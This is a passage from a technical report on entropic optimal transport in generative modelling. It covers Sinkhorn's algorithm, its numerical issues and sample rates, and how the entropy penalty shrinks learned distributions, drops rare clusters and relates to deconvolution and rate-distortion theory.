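The optimal plan is thus a row factor u times K = exp(−cost/ε) times a column factor v. K can be computed from the points in advance, so only u and v need to be found. For two batches of 1,000 points, this reduces the unknowns from a million to 2,000. The problem is also strictly convex, so there is exactly one optimal plan, and any table of this form with the right row and column sums must be that plan.

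### Sinkhorn's algorithm

The row sums require u_i Σ_j K_ij v_j = a_i, and the column sums require v_j Σ_i K_ij u_i = b_j. Each set of equations is easy to solve if the other set of factors is known. Sinkhorn's algorithm alternates between them:

1. Compute K from the distances between the points, and set every v_j to 1.
2. Set u_i = a_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j, which makes every row sum correct and generally spoils the column sums.
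3. Set v_j = b_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i, which makes every column sum correct and spoils the row sums, usually by less than before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of sums are close enough.

In the example of two identical distributions, symmetry makes the first round exact. More rounds are needed if the target has a quarter of its mass at 0 and three quarters at 1, while the generated distribution keeps half at each point and ε stays at 0.5.

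| After | 0 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 | Row sums (should be 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.183 | 0.202 | 0.067 | 0.548 | 0.384, 0.616 |
| Round 2 | 0.203 | 0.278 | 0.047 | 0.472 | 0.481, 0.519 |
| Round 3 | 0.206 | 0.291 | 0.044 | 0.459 | 0.497, 0.503 |
| Limit | 0.207 | 0.293 | 0.043 | 0.457 | 0.500, 0.500 |

The exact plan moves a quarter of the mass from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest in place. The entropic plan moves more than a quarter to the right and also moves some mass to the left.

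Statisticians and economists used this kind of alternating scaling long before Cuturi applied it to transport. Peyré explains why it converges. Step 2 picks the table closest to the current one in KL divergence among all tables with the correct row sums, and step 3 does the same for columns. Each step brings the table closer to the optimal plan in KL divergence.

Each round multiplies K by a vector twice, which takes on the order of n·m operations and runs very quickly on graphics processors. Doubling both batch sizes multiplies the work per round by four, while exact transport needs more than eight times the work. The total work also depends on the number of rounds, which is determined mainly by ε.

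A squared penalty on the plan's density also makes the problem strictly convex, and it gives plans with many zeros, which are closer to exact transport. But Peyré notes that the updates for this penalty need a threshold for each row and column, which takes sorting or selection, whereas the entropic updates need only multiplication and division.

### What goes wrong when ε is small

A small ε keeps the plan close to exact transport, but it causes two numerical problems. The first is underflow, where a number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³, so K_ij becomes zero once the cost exceeds about 103 times ε. In the critic tests of the previous section, matched CIFAR-10 photographs from small batches were about 27 apart, which gives a cost of ½·27², or about 365. With ε = 1, the corresponding entries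 of K would be zero. If every entry in a row is zero, step 2 divides by zero.

The remedy is to work with f and g instead of u and v. In these terms, step 2 becomes

$$f_i=-\varepsilon\log\sum_j b_j\,e^{(g_j-C_{ij})/\varepsilon},$$

and step 3 has the same form with the roles exchanged. The program subtracts the largest exponent in the sum before exponentiating and adds it back after taking the logarithm, so at least one term is always of ordinary size. The formula is a smoothed minimum of C_ij − g_j over the data points. As ε tends to 0 it becomes the ordinary minimum, the c-transform that Mallasto and colleagues used to enforce the critic's constraint.

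Working with logarithms does not cure slow convergence. Peyré calculated the exact speed for two identical standard Gaussians on a line, with the algorithm started from g = 0. With cost ½‖x−y‖², each round multiplies the remaining error in the potentials by at most about

$$\Big(\frac{2}{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+4}}\Big)^{4}.$$

At ε = 0.5 this factor is 0.37, and seven rounds reduce the error a thousandfold. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.98, and the same reduction takes about 345 rounds. The general guarantee for bounded costs is far weaker, ensuring only that the factor is at most 1 − 4e^{−R/ε}, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest cost.

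Approximating the exact transport cost to within an error δ requires ε of order δ, and the known bounds then require about 1/δ² rounds, so halving δ quadruples the rounds. The speed advantage therefore depends on accepting a moderate ε. Training programs also commonly stop early. Genevay and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on generators, ran a fixed number of rounds on each pair of batches.

### A smoother loss

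Entropy is added partly for speed and partly because the exact transport cost between two batches has kinks at positions where the best plan switches from one matching to another.

Take two data points, at 0 and 1, and two generated points, one fixed at 0.5 and the other at t, which can move between 0 and 1. If t is below 0.5, the exact plan matches the moving point to the data point at 0. As soon as t passes 0.5, the plan matches it to the data point at 1 instead, so the pull on the moving point abruptly reverses.

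With entropy, the moving point always goes partly to both data points, and the proportions change smoothly. The average of the data points matched to a generated point, weighted by the mass each receives, is its barycentric projection:

$$T(x_i)=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_j\pi_{ij}\,y_j.$$

At ε = 0.5, the barycentric projection of the moving point is 0.475 when t = 0.4 and 0.525 when t = 0.6. Exact transport would give 0 and 1. A smaller ε makes the change steeper. At ε = 0.01, the projection rises from 0.08 to 0.92 as t goes from 0.45 to 0.55.

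The gradient of OT_ε depends only on this average. Moving x_i changes the costs C_ij, and it also changes the best plan. The second change has no first-order effect, for the same reason as with the best critic: the plan is already optimal. The KL term depends only on the table and the weights, not on where the points are. What remains is the gradient of the costs, averaged under the plan:

$$\nabla_{x_i}OT_\varepsilon=\sum_j\pi_{ij}(x_i-y_j)=a_i\,\big(x_i-T(x_i)\big).$$

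The gradient at a generated point x_i is the point minus its barycentric projection T(x_i), multiplied by the weight a_i. Gradient descent therefore moves the point toward T(x_i), and backpropagation turns these moves into changes to the generator's parameters. In the example of two identical distributions at ε = 0.5, T(0) is 0.27 and T(1) is 0.73. The gradient is not zero even though the generated points already match the data, so gradient descent starts to pull them together.

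The formula requires the optimal plan, but not differentiation through the algorithm that found it. Genevay and colleagues' 2017 method did differentiate through the algorithm, because its loss counted the transport cost under the entropic plan but left out the entropy penalty. The plan therefore did not minimise the loss, and changes in the plan had a first-order effect on it. They treated each round of the algorithm as a layer of a neural network and computed the gradient by automatic differentiation.

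The multipliers f and g have a role like that of the critic in a Wasserstein GAN. For continuous distributions they become functions, known as potentials, and

$$OT_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\max_{f,g}\ \mathbb E_{P}[f(x)]+\mathbb E_{Q}[g(y)]-\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_{P\otimes Q}\Big[e^{(f(x)+g(y)-\frac12\|x-y\|^2)/\varepsilon}\Big]+\varepsilon.$$

The slope of the optimal f at x is x − T(x), so f gives the direction of the push, as the critic does. The exponential term discourages f(x) + g(y) from exceeding the cost but does not prevent it. Reshetova and colleagues point out that neural networks can therefore represent f and g without any constraint, whereas a Wasserstein GAN's critic must be constrained.

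### Fewer samples for the same accuracy

Entropy also reduces the error from estimating the transport cost on batches. For exact transport in d dimensions, this error generally falls only as n^(−1/d) with batch size n, so halving it in 100 dimensions would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many points. With squared distances, the best possible rate is n^(−2/d) when d exceeds 4, according to *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* (González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme, 2026), so halving the error in 100 dimensions would still take 2⁵⁰ times as many points.

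With a fixed ε, the error falls as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so halving it takes four times as many points. Genevay and colleagues proved this in their 2018 paper for distributions on bounded regions. The potentials f and g become smoother as ε grows, and smoother functions are less able to fit the random variation in a sample. But their bound contains the factor e^{κ/ε}, where κ depends on the size of the region and the cost function, so it is too large to be useful when ε is small. Mena and Weed removed this exponential factor in *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport* (2019). Their bound also covers unbounded distributions whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

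The bounds still get worse quickly as ε falls. In ten dimensions, Mena and Weed's bound grows as ε^(−15), so halving ε multiplies it by about 33,000. The main bound of González-Sanz and colleagues, which matches the best earlier result, grows roughly as ε^(−d/2), so the same halving multiplies it by about 32. Here d can be the dimension of whichever of the two supports has fewer dimensions, which helps because a generator's outputs may fill only a low-dimensional surface. But if that surface has a hundred dimensions, halving ε would still multiply the bound by about 2⁵⁰.

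These figures are upper limits and the true errors may be much smaller, but some deterioration is unavoidable as ε falls, because OT_ε then approaches the exact cost, which is hard to estimate (*Lower Complexity Adaptation for Empirical Entropic Optimal Transport*, 2023). In 2018, Genevay and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the uniform distribution on a cube, 300 times for each setting, and measured the Sinkhorn divergence between them, which would be zero with unlimited data. As the samples grew, the error fell at a similar speed for every ε of 1 or more. It fell more slowly for ε below 1, and the gap widened with dimension. Their cost was ‖x−y‖², so their ε = 1 corresponds to 0.5 with the cost ½‖x−y‖².

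The fast rate applies to OT_ε, not to the Wasserstein distance. To estimate the exact cost this way, ε has to shrink as the sample grows, and the rate then depends on the dimension again. González-Sanz and colleagues obtain an error of about n^(−1/(d+2)) by choosing ε to minimise their bound. The squared penalty does better with squared distances, at n^(−2/(d+4)), but its rate also slows as the dimension rises.

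For training, an accurate gradient matters more than an accurate transport cost. González-Sanz and colleagues show that the potentials computed from samples also approach the true ones, with a mean squared error that falls as 1/n. They assume distributions on bounded convex regions with densities that stay away from zero, which excludes image data that lies on thin surfaces. The constant in the error bound also grows as ε^(−(7d+4)) as ε shrinks.

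Reshetova and colleagues studied how the rates affect a generator trained by minimising the squared W2 distance. Without entropy, the error can be of order n^(−2/d) even when the generator is linear and the target is Gaussian. With entropy, the error is of order n^(−1/2) for any data with Gaussian-like tails and any generator with bounded slope. At this rate, training approaches the generator that minimises OT_ε, which can differ from the one that minimises W2.

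## Why does the entropic cost pull generated points toward the mean?

Gradient descent on the entropic cost moves each generated point toward its barycentric projection, the average of the data points that the plan matches to it. In the previous section's example, with half the data at 0 and half at 1, this began to pull two generated points together even though they started exactly on the data. We can find where such points end up using only the gradient formula and a standard identity about variances.

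### Where the points come to rest

Draw a pair (x, y) from the optimal plan, so that x follows the generated distribution and y follows the data. The barycentric projection of x is then the conditional mean E[y | x], and the gradient at x is proportional to x − E[y | x]. If the generator can move every point freely, training stops only when this difference is zero at every generated point:

$$x=\mathbb E[y\mid x].$$

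We can write each data point as y = x + (y − x). Under the stopping condition, y − x averages to zero for every x, so the data are distributed like the generated points with zero-mean noise added. Adding such noise always widens a distribution, so the generated distribution is narrower than the data distribution.

The exact amount follows from the law of total covariance, which holds for any pair of random variables:

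$$\mathrm{Cov}(y)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb E[y\mid x]\big)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y\mid x)\big].$$

At the stopping point E[y | x] is x itself, so

$$\mathbb E[x]=\mathbb E[y],\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x)=\mathrm{Cov}(y)-\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The generated distribution has the same mean as the data, but its covariance is smaller by the average covariance of the data points matched to a single generated point. Summed over all directions, the missing variance equals the average of ‖x − y‖² under the plan, so the transport cost left at the end of training is exactly half the missing variance.

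The shortfall is zero only if each generated point has a single partner, which exact transport can achieve. According to *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), the barycentric projection converges to the exact transport map as ε goes to 0, provided that map is unique. The stopping condition then means that every generated point is at its destination.

When ε is above 0, the optimal plan has no zero entries, so it always splits mass. *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* (Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the optimal plan, from which the same follows for continuous distributions. Some of each generated point's mass is therefore matched to every part of the data, and the generated distribution loses variance in every direction in which the data vary. Peyré points out that for continuous data, the plan that leaves everything in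 place has an infinite KL term, so it is ruled out for any ε above 0.

The stopping condition also limits where individual points can go. Each one is a weighted average of all the data, with every weight positive, so it lies strictly inside the region the data span. In the earlier example of eight discs on a circle, no generated point could rest on the outermost edge of a disc.

### What the argument assumes

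The argument uses the squared-distance cost, whose gradient is a difference between a point and an average. With the plain distance as the cost, each matched data point pulls with the same strength however far away it is, so a generated point settles at a kind of median of its matched data points. The covariance formula no longer holds, but the generated distribution can still shrink. Feydy and colleagues fitted a cloud of points to a target in the unit square with this cost and ε = 0.1, and the cloud's support ended up smaller than the target's.

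The stopping condition x = E[y | x] also depends on the loss including the entropy penalty. Genevay and colleagues' 2017 method leaves the penalty out of its loss, so its points need not stop there.

The assumption that the generator can move every point freely sounds unrealistic for a neural network, but a much weaker one is enough. Suppose only that the network ends in a linear layer with trainable weights, x = A·h(z) + b, where h(z) is the output of the layers before it. At a stopping point, the derivative with respect to b makes x − E[y | x] average to zero. The derivative with respect to A makes it uncorrelated with h(z), and so with x. The remainder y − x is then uncorrelated with x as well, which gives

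$$\mathrm{Cov}(x)=\mathrm{Cov}(y)-\mathrm{Cov}(y-x).$$

Such a generator may put individual points in the wrong places, but its covariance is still too small. The argument applies to the full distributions, and plans computed on small batches add other errors.

### Two data points

The smallest example with something to lose has half the data at −1 and half at +1. Let the generator put half its mass at −a and half at +a, with a between 0 and 1. A generated point at a can go to the near data point, at cost ½(1 − a)², or to the far one, at cost ½(1 + a)². The difference is 2a, so by the same calculation as in the previous section the share of its mass that goes to the far point is

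$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{2a/\varepsilon}}.$$

The barycentric projection of the point is (1 − s)·1 + s·(−1) = 1 − 2s, which equals tanh(a/ε). Substituting the plan back into the cost gives the whole loss as a function of a:

$$OT_\varepsilon=\tfrac12(1+a^2)-\varepsilon\log\cosh(a/\varepsilon).$$

Its derivative is a − tanh(a/ε), so the points stop where

$$a=\tanh(a/\varepsilon).$$

For every ε, a = 0 is a solution, because two points at the mean are pulled equally from both sides. When ε < 1, this solution is a local maximum of the loss along a, and a second solution with a > 0 gives the lowest loss. When ε ≥ 1, the second solution no longer exists and a = 0 gives the lowest loss.

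| ε | Best position a | Share of the data's variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.958 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.710 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 28% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0% |

We can check the variance formula directly. The data have variance 1, and the data matched to one generated point have variance 4s(1 − s), which equals 1 − a² at the stopping point. Subtracting the second from the first gives a², the variance of the generated points.

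A model with more points or unequal weights would do no better. Feydy and colleagues prove that OT_ε is convex in the generated distribution and that the potential f(x) is, up to a constant, the rate at which the loss changes when a little mass is added at x. Here f(x) is ½x² − ε log cosh(x/ε) plus a constant, and it is lowest only at ±a. Moving a little mass anywhere else therefore raises the loss, and because the loss is convex, so does moving a lot.

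The loss of spread speeds up as ε approaches 1 because each move inward leads to another. Suppose ε = 0.9 and the generated points start on the data, at ±1. If each point jumped all the way to its barycentric projection at every step, the point starting at 1 would move to 0.804, 0.713, 0.660, 0.625 and so on down to 0.525. As the points move inward, their distances to the near and far data points become more equal, so the plan splits the mass more evenly and the next target lies further in.

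The threshold of 1 applies to data at ±1. For data at ±r it is r², because the cost grows with the square of distance. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance*, point out more generally that the effect of ε depends on its size relative to the costs, so a value that works well on one dataset can fail badly on another. Séjourné, Feydy and colleagues (2019), in *Sinkhorn Divergences for Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, report that the best fit also shrinks further as ε grows for other targets, a result they credit to Chui and Rangarajan (2000).

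When ε is small, well-separated points shrink only slightly toward the mean, because the plan sends very little mass over the long distances between them. Continuous data have no such gaps, and their shrinkage follows different formulas.

### Why a narrower model costs less

At ε = 0.9, the two parts of the loss show what the generator gains by contracting.

| Generated points | Transport cost | Entropy penalty | OT_ε |
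|---|---|---|---|
| At ±1, exactly on the data | 0.196 | 0.336 | 0.531 |
| At ±0.525 | 0.362 | 0.131 | 0.493 |
| All at 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The data have the worst score of the three. A generator that outputs only the mean gets a better score than the data for any ε above about 0.82.

Moving the two generated points inward from the data by 0.1, with the plan held fixed, lowers the total transport cost. About 90% of the mass previously travelled no distance and now travels 0.1, which adds ½·0.01 per unit of mass, or 0.0045 in total. The other 10% travelled a distance of 2 and now travels 1.9, which reduces the cost by 0.195 per unit, or 0.019 in total. The increase grows with the square of the move, while the reduction is roughly proportional to the move. The reduction is therefore larger for a small enough move, however little mass travels the long distance. The plan can then readjust,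 which lowers the loss further.

OT_ε between the data and itself is above zero, but this alone does not move the loss's minimum, because adding a constant such as 0.3 to a loss everywhere leaves its minimum where it was. Even so, papers often attribute the entropic cost's bias to this positive self-cost. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) do so in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, and Feydy and colleagues introduce the problem in the same way.

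In the two-point example, the self-cost is only loosely related to the best model's error. The data's self-cost is 0.173 at ε = 0.25, about a third of its value at ε = 0.9. Yet the best model is off by less than 0.001 at ε = 0.25 and by 0.475 at ε = 0.9, roughly 700 times as much. Nearly all of the 0.173 is ε log 2, the penalty for matching each of two points to its own partner, and any model with two well-separated points of equal weight incurs it.

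Séjourné and colleagues point out that some other distribution has a lower entropic cost against the data than the data themselves do. This holds for every ε above 0, unless the data are a single point. If the gradient were zero when the generated distribution matched the data, the covariance formula would make the data's covariance smaller than itself, which is impossible. So a generator that has reached the data still has a nonzero gradient, and following it lowers the loss.

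The first such step also narrows the distribution. If every point moves a small fraction η of the way to its barycentric projection, the total variance changes by

$$-\,\eta\;\mathbb E\,\|x-y\|^2$$

to first order, where the average is over the plan between the data and itself. This quantity is negative whenever the plan moves any mass at all. By this measure it is the movement in the self-plan, rather than the total self-cost, that starts the shrinkage.

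The usual correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each distribution's self-cost. The data's self-cost does not depend on the generator, so subtracting it changes the loss's value but not its gradients. Only the generated distribution's self-cost affects training. *Sinkhorn-Drifting Generative Models* (He, Khangaonkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting force on a generated point as the average of its matched data points minus the average of its matched generated points. With the uncorrected loss, the second term is the point's own position.

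### The limit of a very strong penalty

Xie and colleagues gave a simpler argument for the shrinkage, which considers only the extreme case. With the independent plan, which is the limit as ε tends to infinity, the loss is just the average cost between two unrelated points. Expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|x-y\|^2=\tfrac12\Big(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(y)+\|\mathbb E[x]-\mathbb E[y]\|^2\Big),$$

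where Var is the total variance over all coordinates. The generator controls the first and last terms. It can make both zero by placing every output at the mean of the data, and nothing else reaches that minimum.

Their formula uses ‖x − y‖², without the factor of ½. It also has an extra factor of n², where n is the number of points, because their sum over pairs omits the weight of 1/n² that the plan gives each pair. Since n is fixed during training, the extra factor rescales the loss without moving its minimum.

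Feydy and colleagues note that when the cost is the plain distance, the points collapse to the median of the data instead of the mean. Peyré shows the squared-distance case by fitting a cloud of points to a target made of two overlapping Gaussians. The cloud kept both modes at small ε and collapsed toward the target's mean at large ε.

Xie and colleagues infer from the limit of infinite ε that a moderate ε will partly shrink the distribution. The inference is correct, but it needs the covariance argument, because a problem that appears in the limit can be absent at every finite ε.

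The limit also makes total collapse look more remote than it is. For data in a bounded region, collapse is complete at a finite ε. Put the mean of the data at the origin and suppose that every generated point sits there. The potential is then

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\varepsilon\log\mathbb E\big[e^{x\cdot y/\varepsilon}\big].$$

If no two data points are more than a distance D apart, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, shows that

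$$f(x)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|x\|^2\Big(1-\frac{D^2}{4\varepsilon}\Big).$$

When ε is at least D²/4, f is lowest at the origin, and by convexity no other distribution scores lower than the single point. For data at ±1, D is 2, so the bound is 1, the threshold found above. For the previous section's data at 0 and 1, D is 1, so the threshold is 0.25. That section used ε = 0.5, twice the threshold, so the two generated points that began to drift together would have kept moving until they met at 0.5.

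## How much does the learned distribution shrink, and which parts of the data are lost?

According to the covariance formula, the generated distribution's covariance equals the data's covariance minus the average covariance of the data points matched to a single generated point. Calculating that average requires the optimal plan, which Reshetova and colleagues worked out for Gaussian data in their 2021 paper.

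### Gaussian data lose the same amount in every direction

In their setting, the data follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean zero, and the generator multiplies r standard Gaussian numbers by a matrix, where r is at most d. Without entropic regularisation, the best such generator performs principal component analysis. It reproduces the data's variance along the r directions in which the data vary most and has zero variance along the others.

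With entropy, the best generator uses the same directions but has less variance in each. If the data have variance Λ_i along the i-th direction, the generator has variance

$$\max(\Lambda_i-\varepsilon,\;0).$$

Suppose the data have variances 4, 1 and 0.25 along three directions, the generator has three noise inputs, and ε = 0.5.

| Variance in the data | Variance learned | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
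| 4 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The generated points lie on a flat sheet, with no thickness in the third direction. The same ε barely affects the widest direction. In photographs, the directions with little variance tend to correspond to fine detail, so one would expect the loss to show there first.

The proof treats one direction at a time. Let D be the average squared distance between matched points, so that the transport cost is ½D. Once we know x, the remaining uncertainty about y is at most that of a Gaussian with variance D. Before, it was that of a Gaussian with variance Λ. The plan therefore carries at least ½log(Λ/D) of information, and the loss is at least

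$$\tfrac12 D+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\log\frac{\Lambda}{D}\qquad\text{for } D\le\Lambda.$$

Along a direction where the data has variance Λ, the lower bound on the loss is smallest at D = ε, where D is the mean squared distance between data points and their generated points. If Λ is below ε, the bound keeps falling as D increases to Λ, where the plan carries no information. A plan reaches the bound if each data point equals its generated point plus independent Gaussian noise of variance D, which requires the generated points to have variance Λ − D. With several directions, the total information is at least the sum of the information in each direction, so the bound can be minimised separately for each one. If the generator can use only r directions, the loss is lowest when it uses the r directions in which the data has the largest variance.

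The bound also holds for nonlinear generators, so when r equals d, no neural network, however flexible, could do better on Gaussian data.

The same covariance matrix also minimises the squared difference between the generated and true covariance matrices plus 2ε times the sum of the generated variances. Statisticians use this kind of penalty to fill in missing entries of a matrix because it favours solutions with few nonzero directions.

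### The learned distribution is the data with Gaussian noise removed

In the Gaussian proof, the data equal the generated points plus independent noise of variance ε, except along directions that were too narrow to begin with. Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution*, proved a version of this for data of any shape. Suppose every data point y_i is a draw from an unknown distribution P plus Gaussian noise of variance ε in each coordinate. Recovering P from such observations is called deconvolution, and one standard method is to choose the P with the highest likelihood. Rigollet and Weed proved that this P also minimises OT_ε between P and the data.

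The proof starts from an identity known as the Gibbs variational principle. For one data point y,

$$-\varepsilon\log\int e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\varepsilon}\,dP(x)=\min_{q}\Big\{\int\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\,dq(x)+\varepsilon\,KL(q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

The left-hand side is ε times the negative log-likelihood of y, up to a constant. On the right, q is a distribution over the clean points that might have produced y. Averaging over the data and stacking the q's into one table gives a plan π, so maximising the likelihood means minimising

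$$\min_{\pi}\int\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\,d\pi+\varepsilon\,KL(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes Q)$$

over P, where Q is the data distribution. This is the entropic transport cost with one constraint missing: the data side of π has to match Q, but the generated side need not match P. Removing a constraint can only lower a minimum, so this loss never exceeds OT_ε.

Let P′ be the marginal of the best π on the generated side. The KL term splits into KL(π‖P′⊗Q) + KL(P′‖P). If P′ differs from P, replacing P with P′ removes the second term and lowers the loss. So P′ must equal P at the best P, which makes π an ordinary transport plan and the two losses equal. Since OT_ε is never smaller than the other loss, it has its minimum at the same P.

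With unlimited data, the learned distribution is the one that is closest to the data in KL divergence after it is blurred with Gaussian noise of variance ε. If blurring some distribution reproduces the data exactly, that distribution is the one learned. Minimising the entropic cost is therefore equivalent to the noisy likelihood training described in the first section, except that no noise is added to the samples. The standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel mentioned there corresponds to ε = 0.01.

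### A condition on the model

Rigollet and Weed's proof replaces P with P′, so P′ must also be in the model class. They therefore require the class to be closed under domination, meaning that if it contains P, it also contains every distribution that gives zero probability to every event that P does. This holds for the class of all distributions, for all distributions with a density, and for all distributions on at most k points, but not for a family with a fixed shape whose members differ only in position and width.

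The counterexample compares two models, with noise of variance 1. P₁ has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, while P₂ has half at 2 and half at 6. Suppose the data consist of a single observation, y = 2. A transport plan has to bring all the mass of the model to that point, which costs 2 for P₁ and 4 for P₂, so the entropic cost selects P₁. The likelihood depends mostly on the nearest point of each model, and P₂ has a point exactly at 2, so the observation is nearly four times as likely under P₂. The entropic cost and the likelihood select different models for every y between 1.01 and 3. If the observation comes from P₁ plus noise, this happens with probability at least 0.15.

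A neural generator with a fixed noise distribution generally fails the condition, because it can't reweight its outputs freely. This doesn't matter if the network can produce the best distribution overall, since that distribution is then also the best in the network's class. Otherwise the theorem describes only what a more flexible network would learn. Rigollet and Weed note that the loss with the missing constraint agrees with maximum likelihood for every class, and they suggest using it in statistical work.

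Vayer and Lasalle (2025), in *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport*, connect the theorem to expectation–maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting a mixture of Gaussians. Each round of the algorithm computes the best plan without the constraint on the generated side, then updates the weights and moves each centre to the average of the data matched to it, its barycentric projection. The two generated points in the previous section that moved from 1 to 0.804, 0.713 and so on were following this algorithm exactly, fitting two Gaussians of variance 0.9 to data at −1 and 1.

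### Clusters narrow, then become points, then merge

The theorem gives an exact answer when the data equal any distribution α plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², a case worked out in *Estimating the Rate-Distortion Function by Wasserstein Gradient Descent* (Yang, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023). Adding noise of variance σ² is the same as adding noise of variance σ² − ε and then more noise of variance ε, so for every ε up to σ², the best generator produces α plus noise of variance σ² − ε.

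A mixture of Gaussian clusters has this form. As long as ε is below the variance of the narrowest cluster, each cluster keeps its centre and weight and loses ε of variance in every direction. There is no simple formula in general for larger ε, but the table shows what happens in an example where half the data comes from a Gaussian centred at −1 and half from one centred at 1, each with variance 0.25. In the rows where the best distribution is two points at ±a, a solves a = E[y tanh(ay/ε)], the same equation as for two data points but averaged over the data.

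| ε | Best generated distribution | Share of the data's variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Gaussians at ±1 with variance 0.15 | 92% |
| 0.25 | Two points, at ±1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | Two points, at ±0.95 | 73% |
| 0.75 | Two points, at ±0.84 | 57% |
| 1 | Two points, at ±0.63 | 32% |
| 1.25 or more | One point, at 0 | 0% |

Yang and colleagues plot the same sequence for a similar mixture. The variation inside the clusters disappears first, while their centres stay exactly right. The centres move only after that variation is gone.

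When clusters have different widths and lie far apart compared with √ε, each behaves almost as if it were alone. The wide ones narrow and the tight ones become points, with their weights nearly unchanged. In the first section's example of eight discs on a circle, each disc has variance 0.0025 in any direction, so it contracts to its centre once ε reaches 0.0025. The whole ring collapses to the middle only when ε reaches about 2, which is 800 times larger. Between these values, counting clusters may not reveal that every disc has lost all its internal variation. Just above 0.0025, the W2 distance between the learned distribution and the data would be only about 0.07.

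### When clusters merge or disappear

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, calculated when a single generated point splits in two as the penalty weakens. Deterministic annealing is a clustering method that starts with a strong entropy penalty, which pulls all cluster centres to the mean, and weakens it slowly to avoid poor solutions. In this report's convention, a centre splits when ε falls to the variance of the data assigned to it, measured along the direction in which those data vary most.

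The reason is visible in a small calculation. Put all the generated mass at the centre, then move half of it by δ one way and half by δ the other way. For small δ, the loss changes by about

$$\tfrac12\delta^2\Big(1-\frac{v}{\varepsilon}\Big),$$

where v is the variance of the data along that direction. Splitting pays only if v is larger than ε. For two equal, tight clusters a distance d apart, v is d²/4, so they merge at the threshold already found for two data points.

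Rose's example is a mixture of six Gaussians with equal variance. The printed settings are values of an inverse temperature β, with ε = 1/(2β). At β = 0 there is one cluster. The figure shows two clusters at β = 0.0049, three at 0.0056, four at 0.0100, five at 0.0156 and all six at 0.0347. By 0.0605 there are nineteen, because ε has fallen below the variance of the Gaussians and the best distribution no longer consists of a few points.

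Rose notes that a new cluster can also appear without a split, starting with no mass and gaining it gradually, but reports only preliminary results on when this happens. This matters for rare clusters. Suppose that 99% of the data sit at one point and 1% at another, a distance d away. The variance is 0.0099d², so the splitting rule alone would suggest that the rare cluster vanishes once ε exceeds that value. But a rare data point is e^{d²/2ε} times more likely under a generated point at its own position than under one at the main cluster. Putting a little mass there lowers the loss as long as this ratio exceeds about 100, which holds for ε up to about 0.11d².

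More generally, a tight cluster holding a small share w of the data disappears when ε reaches roughly d²/(2 log(1/w)). A 1% cluster is lost at less than half the ε at which two equal clusters merge. Making the cluster a hundred times rarer only halves the ε at which it is lost. Above this threshold, the generator puts no mass near the cluster, so here entropy causes mode dropping as well as shrinkage.

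The previous section showed that total collapse occurs when ε ≥ D²/4, if no two data points are more than D apart. By the splitting rule, it cannot occur while ε is below the data's largest variance in any direction. For data spread evenly over an interval of length 1, these limits are 1/4 and 1/12, and collapse happens at ε = 1/12.

Whatever the shape of the data, Yang and colleagues prove that a best distribution x satisfies

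$$\mathbb E[f(x)]\le\mathbb E[f(y)]$$

for every convex function f. When f is a square, this is the limit on variance again. Choosing the amount by which a coordinate exceeds some threshold shows that the average overshoot cannot grow either, however extreme the threshold. Their proof moves every generated point to its barycentric projection, which lowers the transport cost unless the points are already there and cannot raise the KL term.

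### The generator as a compressed version of the data

Information theorists knew this minimisation long before anyone used it to train generators. Rate–distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, concerns lossy compression: how much information a code must keep about each data point if the average error is to stay below some limit. The answer is the smallest possible mutual information between a data point y and its reproduction x, subject to that limit. Replacing the limit with a price ε per unit of information gives the problem

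$$\min\;\mathbb E\big[\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\big]+\varepsilon\,I(x;y),$$

where the data distribution is fixed and the reproductions can follow any distribution.

The KL term in OT_ε is this mutual information. Minimising OT_ε over all generated distributions is therefore the same as solving the rate-distortion problem, as Yang and colleagues show with an argument that goes back to Imre Csiszár's work in 1974. Generated points correspond to the code's reproductions, and the generator omits any detail that would reduce the error by less than it would increase the information penalty.

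Even a simple code shrinks the distribution it reproduces. Cover and Thomas's textbook chapter *Rate Distortion Theory* gives the example of storing a number drawn from a standard Gaussian with one bit. The best reproductions are −0.80 and 0.80, which have variance 0.64 instead of 1 because each is the average of the numbers it replaces.

For Gaussian data, the optimal code follows a rule called reverse water-filling. The code allows an error of ε in every direction. If a direction has less variance than ε, the code uses no bits on it and reproduces only the mean. Reshetova and colleagues found the same result for generators and point out the connection. In the example with variances 4, 1 and 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the code uses 1.5 bits for the first direction, half a bit for the second and none for the third.

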